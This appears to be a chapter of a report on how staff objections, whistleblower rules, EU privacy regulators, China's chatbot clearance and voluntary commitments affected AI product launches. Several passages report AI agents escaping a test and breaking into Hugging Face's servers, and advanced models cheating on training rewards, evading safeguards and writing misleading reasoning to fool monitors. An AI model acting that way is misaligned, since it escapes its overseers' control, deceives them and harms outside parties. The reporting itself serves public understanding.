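Many of the people who left OpenAI said very little about why. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox described one likely reason for this silence, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

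Jacob Hilton, the researcher who later commented on the test in India, had signed. He said he did so only to keep his equity (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on safety at OpenAI, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported that nearly $2 million was at stake.

OpenAI reversed its position within a week. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

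In a public statement quoted by IT Brew (2024), Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the threat to people's equity. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained company documents that contained those terms and had been signed by Altman and other executives. His signature does not prove that he read the documents closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

No court or regulator had ordered the change. Sayidali and her co-authors credit media coverage for it and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never taken anyone's equity. The change did not affect any product, but it let former employees describe OpenAI's products without risking most of their savings.

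### The "right to warn" letter and later protections

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know far more about their systems' dangers than they are required to disclose. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

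They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity.
2. Employees and former employees could report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They could also raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

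In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, employees should try it before going public. They did not ask for any say over launches, so a company could adopt all four principles and still release a model that its entire safety staff opposed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously, although the company had just withdrawn its threat to people's equity. They evidently thought the company could still punish them in other ways. An employer can dismiss someone or pass them over for promotion without mentioning the complaint that prompted the decision.

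In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect workers who report a dangerous flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. A worker who faced retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary last updated in June 2026. The bill was still in committee then, and in October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for its passage.

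The states have moved faster. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees, though late amendments narrowed the group (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*). An attorney general can investigate and sue a company, so a report sent there is more likely to affect a product than an open letter is.

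### ChatGPT's adult mode

The best-documented case in which staff objections preceded a product's cancellation is OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer them to verified adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a Decoder article summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, states that he had not warned employees and that OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing only hours earlier. OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026.

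Employees warned that OpenAI's erotica project could lead to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Some doubted that it fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and one former senior employee cited it as a main reason for leaving. Futurism reported that Beiermeister had told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot.

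All eight members of the wellbeing council opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them that month. They expected that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age limit. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it would go ahead regardless.

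The planned erotic mode also had technical problems. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but its system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have reached the erotic mode. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

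In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again but said the feature was still coming. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely and said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in September. ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica stayed in place.

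Staff objections probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to give up the adult mode, but they had not been enough to stop the project in January. By March investors were objecting too, and some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web thought the investors' objections might have been decisive. OpenAI was also abandoning side projects, and it wound down its Sora video app in the same week. It therefore lost fairly little by giving up the adult mode, and the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if employees objected to its most profitable model.

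No known law or official had forbidden OpenAI to offer erotica to adults, but several states had passed or proposed laws requiring platforms to verify ages before showing adult material, and OpenAI's age estimates might not have satisfied them. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating how chatbots affect children. The entry under legal duty should be "threatened", although the threat concerned children's access and not the feature itself.

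### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 security breach in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. When news of their dismissal broke on 1 October, OpenAI said all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

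Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave accounts that differ from OpenAI's, and Wang's also differs from the other two. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said a manager had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access she had asked the IT department to remove.

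In a joint letter, the three fired researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's new Astra model to the press. They urged the company to let outside auditors work inside it and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to restrict METR's access. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details needed to check that statement.

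Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI controls its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They noted that it had released GPT-6 Astra although its own technical documentation described the model as harder to monitor, and that two days before the firings its president had signed a White House pledge to work with outside evaluators. All three commentators support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. But even if OpenAI is right about the rules, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have reason to be more careful about what they share. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

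### The November 2026 debate over unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and the sources said the unreleased models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

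The sources gave two main reasons. First, more capable models get better at earning their training rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. A third proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public, perhaps while offering outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

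Keeping a model internal would stop strangers from misusing it, but would not prevent harm from the model's own actions. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

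Mills's report draws on two dozen sources, which makes it much stronger than most anonymous reports. But they are a tiny share of the two companies' employees, and alarmed employees are more likely to contact a journalist. Several sources told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Worried employees may have helped cause the training delay that Amodei announced six days later, but Anthropic was also under outside pressure, and Amodei did not attribute the delay to a staff revolt.

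### Whether departures help or hurt

When safety staff leave, a company may face less internal opposition to its next model. OpenAI has lost the leaders of two teams that were preparing for dangerous systems, and it dissolved both teams. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in their letter that those who remain may also become more cautious.

People who leave can say things that employees cannot. The scandal over exit agreements began with former employees, who also made up most of the signatories of the "right to warn" letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason for Grassley's bill.

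Staff departures both weaken and strengthen restraint, but the strengthening takes longer. A company can launch several models in the time Congress takes to consider one bill, and two and a half years after the Superalignment team broke up, the federal protections its former colleagues wanted still do not exist. So far, departures have probably weakened restraint at the next launch more than they have strengthened it.

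The loss is easy to exaggerate, however, because a team that cannot get the computing power its employer promised may not have much influence to lose. There is no evidence that Sutskever or Leike would have stopped a later launch by staying. Employees who keep their jobs and can speak to outside evaluators are probably more useful than those who resign in protest, because they know about the next model before its release. Korbak and Balesni had such jobs until OpenAI dismissed them.

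## Launches delayed or altered in Europe and China

In most of the cases so far, a company decided for itself and outsiders had to guess how much the law had influenced it. Differences in launches between regions give better evidence. When a company offers a chatbot in London but not in Paris, its principles and the model's abilities are the same in both cities, so the difference must come from something local, such as the law, the officials who enforce it, the language or the market.

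In the European Union, most delays and changes to launches have come from data-protection law, under which companies can launch without permission but regulators can intervene before or after the launch. In China, a public chatbot needs official clearance before it launches.

### What data-protection law requires of a chatbot

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any commercial use of information about identifiable people. Chatbot developers use such information when they train a model on text that mentions real people and when they process what users type.

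The developer needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. For training, developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means that they have a good reason to use the data and people's own interests do not outweigh it. People may then object. The developer must also explain what it does with the data, correct or erase false information on request, and normally report a serious leak within 72 hours. Before any use that is likely to be high-risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment describing the risks and how it will reduce them.

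None of these duties limits how capable a model may be. But a regulator can order a company to change its practices, or to stop processing people's data temporarily or permanently. A hosted chatbot has to process a question to answer it, so an order to stop processing Italians' data in effect closes the chatbot in Italy. For the most serious breaches, the regulator can also fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

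A company with its main European office in one EU country deals mostly with that country's regulator, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for all four. In early 2023 OpenAI had no recognised main European office, so any national regulator could act against it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

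On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists wider concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages.

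On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The same regulation applied in France and Germany, but ChatGPT stayed available there because regulators had not used their powers to stop it.

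On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI took nine measures. The table combines two of them, both about the right to object.

| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| Show this notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a window for returning users |
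| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interests |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | Added online objection forms |
| Correct false personal information, or erase it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction |
| Ask users' ages and keep out minors | Refused anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
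| Propose a real age check by 31 May and introduce it by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in late September |
| Run an information campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block and two days before the deadline for the first seven measures. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that users saw links to the new policy and a button to confirm their age.

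OpenAI did not do everything the regulator had asked. In *ChatGPT*, its announcement of the conditions, the Garante had said that Italian users would have to declare they were over 18, but OpenAI also let in teenagers who ticked a box about their parents. A ten-year-old could also type a false date of birth. One check OpenAI later proposed would estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. It would catch many young children but could not reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The Garante also objected strongly to the information campaign.

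Still, OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without these notices, forms and age questions, and it added them within four weeks of the order. That timing strongly suggests that the order prompted the changes. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the company applied many of them across Europe. OpenAI lost four weeks in one national market and some engineering time, but it did not have to alter the model.

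The changes outlasted the punishment. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court held that it should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

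The judgment was about who could punish OpenAI, so it did not clear the company of the breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the ruling, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap, because a company could launch without a European office, break the rules, and open one before any regulator finished its case. The Irish regulator could still take up the old breaches, but the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The emergency order changed the product within a month, and the formal case ended three years later with no penalty.

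### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. In May it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June. Graham Doyle, the DPC's deputy commissioner, said in a statement carried by Silicon Republic that the regulator had seen neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment days before the planned date. The DPC sent Google a list of questions, and Google paused the launch.

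Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and let users stop it from reviewing their conversations. Google also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil* (Meyer, 2023) notes that Brazil, where Bard launched the same day, has a strong data-protection law modelled on the European one. That fits the theory that Google was holding Bard back from places with such laws.

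Britain kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet its residents could join Bard's waiting list from the first day. Google may have expected fewer questions from the British regulator, or may have wanted to start with English speakers. Either way, the delay in the EU depended on what a particular regulator did as well as on the rules it enforced.

### Meta AI's pause and partial launch

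Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers an assistant called Meta AI, built on its Llama models. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train Llama on the public posts of adults in Europe. It then sent Europeans more than two billion notifications with a link to an objection form. On 14 June it paused the plan, shortly before training was due to start.

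Accounts of that decision differ. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta", while Fratta (2024), writing for the company in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, said that the DPC had requested a delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta had been "ordered" to pause. The public record contains no formal order, but Meta was under a legal duty and had good reason to take the request seriously. The threat of enforcement was credible because the DPC had legal powers over Meta, and it went to court against X two months later.

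Fratta also announced that Meta could not yet launch its assistant in Europe, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". The assistant arrived in 41 European countries in March 2025. Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations* reported that Meta had not trained this version on EU users' data. Since Meta could launch without that data, the regulator's request had not forced the nine-month wait, though Meta may have decided by then that a weaker product was better than none.

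Meta AI launched in Europe with fewer features than it had in the United States. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) promised a chat function in six languages, but users could not generate or edit images. Meta said it aimed to match the American version later. Because of the delay, Meta probably lost some ground to ChatGPT and other assistants already available in Europe, although Meta AI was free and had more than 700 million monthly users elsewhere.

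Meta resumed its training plans separately. The DPC had asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position on AI models, and the board issued one in December 2024. Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) reported Meta's announcement in April 2025 that it would go ahead. Meta set a start date of 27 May. According to the DPC (2025), Meta had changed its first proposal by giving people more notice and a simpler objection form, removing identifying details from some data, and adding filters to the training data and the model's answers. Meta also had to report to the regulator in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

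### The Llama models that Meta would not license in Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta objected to regulators' handling of the GDPR, not to the EU's AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. It continued to offer text-only Llama models in Europe.

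Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, it had to enforce this decision through the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to the multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies based mainly there. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain the models. The restriction was therefore narrower than Engadget had warned in *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*, which said the decision might stop anyone from offering such products in Europe. Meta's guidance for developers, still online in August 2026, allows an EU resident who works for a company based outside the EU to use the models at work but not for personal projects.

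No regulator is known to have asked for this restriction, and it does little to protect privacy. If a model contains Europeans' personal data, restricting its licence does not remove that data, and a French start-up's use of the model is no more intrusive than an American one's. The restriction may reduce Meta's legal exposure as a supplier to European developers. It also puts European businesses at a disadvantage because of a dispute between Meta and its regulators, which gives those businesses a reason to complain to their governments.

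Meta told Axios that it would release the models in Britain because it did not see the same uncertainty there. But Britain's regulator, the ICO, had also asked Meta to pause its training plans in June 2024, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta launched its assistant in Britain that October, five months before it did so in the EU, according to Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025). Both regulators had asked for a pause under similar laws, so how quickly each settled its questions probably mattered more than the wording of the laws.

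### X, LinkedIn and changes to training data

Regulators have also restricted training data without delaying any product. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied urgently to the High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The Cross-Border Data Forum called this the first time a lead regulator had used such powers over AI.

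X kept Grok running, so its users noticed nothing. The company undertook not to train Grok again on posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, but outsiders can't easily tell how much a model has already learned from such data. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a broader inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

LinkedIn went to the regulator earlier, telling the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to start training on European members' data that November. After the DPC's review, LinkedIn planned to use fewer kinds of data, from a shorter period. It also improved its protections for members under 18 and added filters to exclude sensitive material such as posts about trade unions. It still planned to start in early November. The DPC (2025) said that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training, but that it saw no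 need for further intervention at present.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a chatbot app in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

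The Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that this ban was still in force, and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI had faced the same kind of emergency order from the same regulator, and resumed service after four weeks. The comparison suggests that the length of a ban depends heavily on whether the company wants the market enough to negotiate. DeepSeek had less reason to negotiate because its app was free and it had no European office.

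The order could not remove DeepSeek's models from Italy, because the company had published the weights. It therefore does almost nothing about any danger in the models themselves. If an Italian firm runs the models itself, its users' questions never reach DeepSeek, which is better for privacy than using the app.

### How much of a regional delay the law explains

Regulators don't cause all of a company's delay in launching products in Europe. For three products, the table shows the total delay and how much of it came after a regulator intervened.

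| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Total gap | After a regulator intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | About 1 month |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Multimodal Llama | September 2024 | Still barred to EU developers in August 2026 | At least 23 months | No known request to withhold it |

Some of the remaining time may reflect caution about European law, but some would have passed anyway. Google added dozens of languages to Bard when it launched in the EU, which takes time. Meta AI reached India in June 2024, nine months after the United States, a delay nobody has attributed to the GDPR. Companies often start at home and expand as they acquire the computers and staff to serve more people.

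In Europe, a delay that users could easily blame on privacy or AI rules may stem from another law. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to rivals.

Companies also have a motive to exaggerate regulation's role in delays. A delay attributed to regulation annoys customers, who may then press politicians to loosen the rules. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that a Meta policy director told a Stockholm audience in February 2025 that strict rules had slowed the arrival of the company's AI glasses. In the same month, another Meta executive called Europe's draft code of practice for AI models "unworkable and technically infeasible". These statements do not prove that Meta delayed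 anything as a tactic. Its dispute with the DPC and the risk of a large fine were both real. But the restriction on multimodal Llama, which no regulator requested and which has outlasted the training dispute, looks at least partly like a bargaining position.

These doubts mostly don't apply to the Italian block on ChatGPT. OpenAI had already launched there, so neither translation nor a shortage of computers explains the sudden withdrawal, and an official order gives the date. Bard's delay is nearly as clear a case because Google had planned a launch date and missed it after the DPC's questions.

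### How China clears a chatbot for the public

Getting the state's permission is part of launching an AI service in China. Seven government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt laboratories and companies that use a model only internally.

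Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice officials have applied this phrase to general-purpose chatbots. The process has four main steps:

1. The company assesses its own service, including the training data, the filters and the model's answers, or hires someone else to do so.
2. It puts a bank of test questions to the model and records how often the answers are acceptable.
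3. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its user agreement. Officials can try the model themselves and ask for changes.
4. The national office reviews the file. If it accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company may open it to everyone.

A company that must file cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public until the authorities accept the filing, so the process works much like a licence. An app that only connects to a model already on the list can usually go through a simpler local registration.

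In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that lists the 31 risks the tests cover, in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

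The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When assessors draw 1,000 or more of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. To limit excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of a third set. This set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics altogether, and the chatbot has to give answers that officials find acceptable.

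The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 generative AI services on its list at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. These figures show that the process does not permanently exclude most companies, but they do not show how many applicants had to change a model, waited for months or gave up.

### Ernie Bot

Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. At first, individuals needed an invitation code to try it, and business customers could apply for access through Baidu's cloud service. Baidu opened it to the general public on 31 August, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect.

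Baidu may have had reasons besides the law to wait. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had admitted at the presentation that Ernie Bot was not perfect, and he showed recordings instead of a live demonstration. Investors were disappointed and the shares fell. In that position, Baidu might well have wanted a few months of private testing, as many Western companies have.

Official clearance almost certainly set the date of the public opening. Two other Chinese developers, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, opened chatbots to the public on the same Thursday as Baidu, and the three competitors are unlikely to have all finished improving their products at once. Earlier Chinese rules on algorithms and synthetic media already called for filings and security assessments, and the authorities had published a draft of the Interim Measures in April. Baidu therefore had a legal reason to be careful throughout the invitation-only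 period.

The delay probably hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because Baidu's Chinese competitors also needed clearance and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. A rule that holds back every competitor avoids the problem Anthropic faced in 2022, when its restraint lasted only until OpenAI launched a chatbot.

The version of Ernie Bot that users received was also censored. It avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and some questions about China's leaders. Baidu would have built in such limits even without a new approval process, since Chinese internet companies have long had to censor political material. The process made the limits a condition of launch and gave officials a chance to test them.

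### Whether the changes reduced harm

Europe's interventions gave people more control over their data, but there is little evidence about how much harm they prevented. Nobody has published a figure for how many Italian children the age question kept off ChatGPT, and any child could get past it by lying. The right to have false statements corrected is less useful while the developer does not know how to correct them. The changes to Bard were mostly notices and settings, which help only the people who read and use them.

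Fourteen months after letting Bard launch in the EU, the DPC announced in *Data Protection Commission launches inquiry into Google AI model* (2024) that it was investigating whether Google should have written an impact assessment before developing PaLM 2, the model behind Bard at the time. The month's delay before the launch had improved Bard's privacy controls but had not settled whether Google had built the model lawfully.

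Delaying training on people's data, though, can itself protect them. Meta promised to leave out the posts of anyone who objected before training began. Later objections are much harder to honour, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's posts from a finished model. Meta's pause therefore gave Europeans about eleven more months to object or to make their posts private. LinkedIn's case is even stronger evidence of a real improvement, because the company used less data than it had planned and did not have to postpone the start.

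None of the European cases changed whether a model could help someone write malware or plan an attack. Data-protection regulators were not testing for those abilities, so a model could meet all their demands and still be dangerous.

The Chinese process places more restrictions on what a model may say. Its tests for discrimination, violent material and bad medical advice may well have made some chatbots safer, but a service can pass while failing up to one question in ten, and the authorities have not published evidence of the effect on users. The process also prevents people from getting honest answers about their own government. The months Baidu spent waiting for clearance did not protect citizens trying to learn what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, for whom the approved chatbot is worse than an unapproved one.

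## Voluntary promises and the laws that made them enforceable

Governments first asked developers for voluntary promises about dangers that data-protection law doesn't cover, such as models helping with weapons or cyberattacks. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that turn some of these promises into legal duties, so we can compare what companies did before and after those promises became enforceable.

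### What companies did about their White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

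Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

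The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got those points automatically because they made no such models.

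A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, because the details would help a thief. A score can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 17% is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell how well companies guarded their weights, but weak evidence that the security was bad.

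None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company postponed or changed a release. A developer could test a model, publish alarming results, launch it on schedule and still get full marks. The scores also cannot show which actions companies took because of the commitments and which they would have taken anyway.

### The Seoul commitments and a late model card

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, not all of them White House signatories, made promises that did concern releases. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

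The leading signatories have since retreated from promises of this kind. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the latest AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, rates nine AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI, but Anthropic's own record of its policy changes supports the finding about Anthropic. No developer has publicly cited the Seoul commitments as its reason for stopping a launch.

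Google's lapse over Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller and easier to repair. The company published the model card about three weeks after the public preview of March 2025, and said the release was still experimental. Critics thought the delay broke Google's promises of openness. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

By then the card had been public for four months. Users had access to Gemini throughout, no law required Google to publish sooner, and Google faced little except some criticism for the late card. The commitments set no deadline for a safety report and did not define when a preview becomes a release, so neither side could prove its case. Google's explanation was still poor, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

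### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

California's first bill on dangerous AI models would have required safety tests of some of them before release. OpenAI and other large companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote a milder one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened this bill too. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

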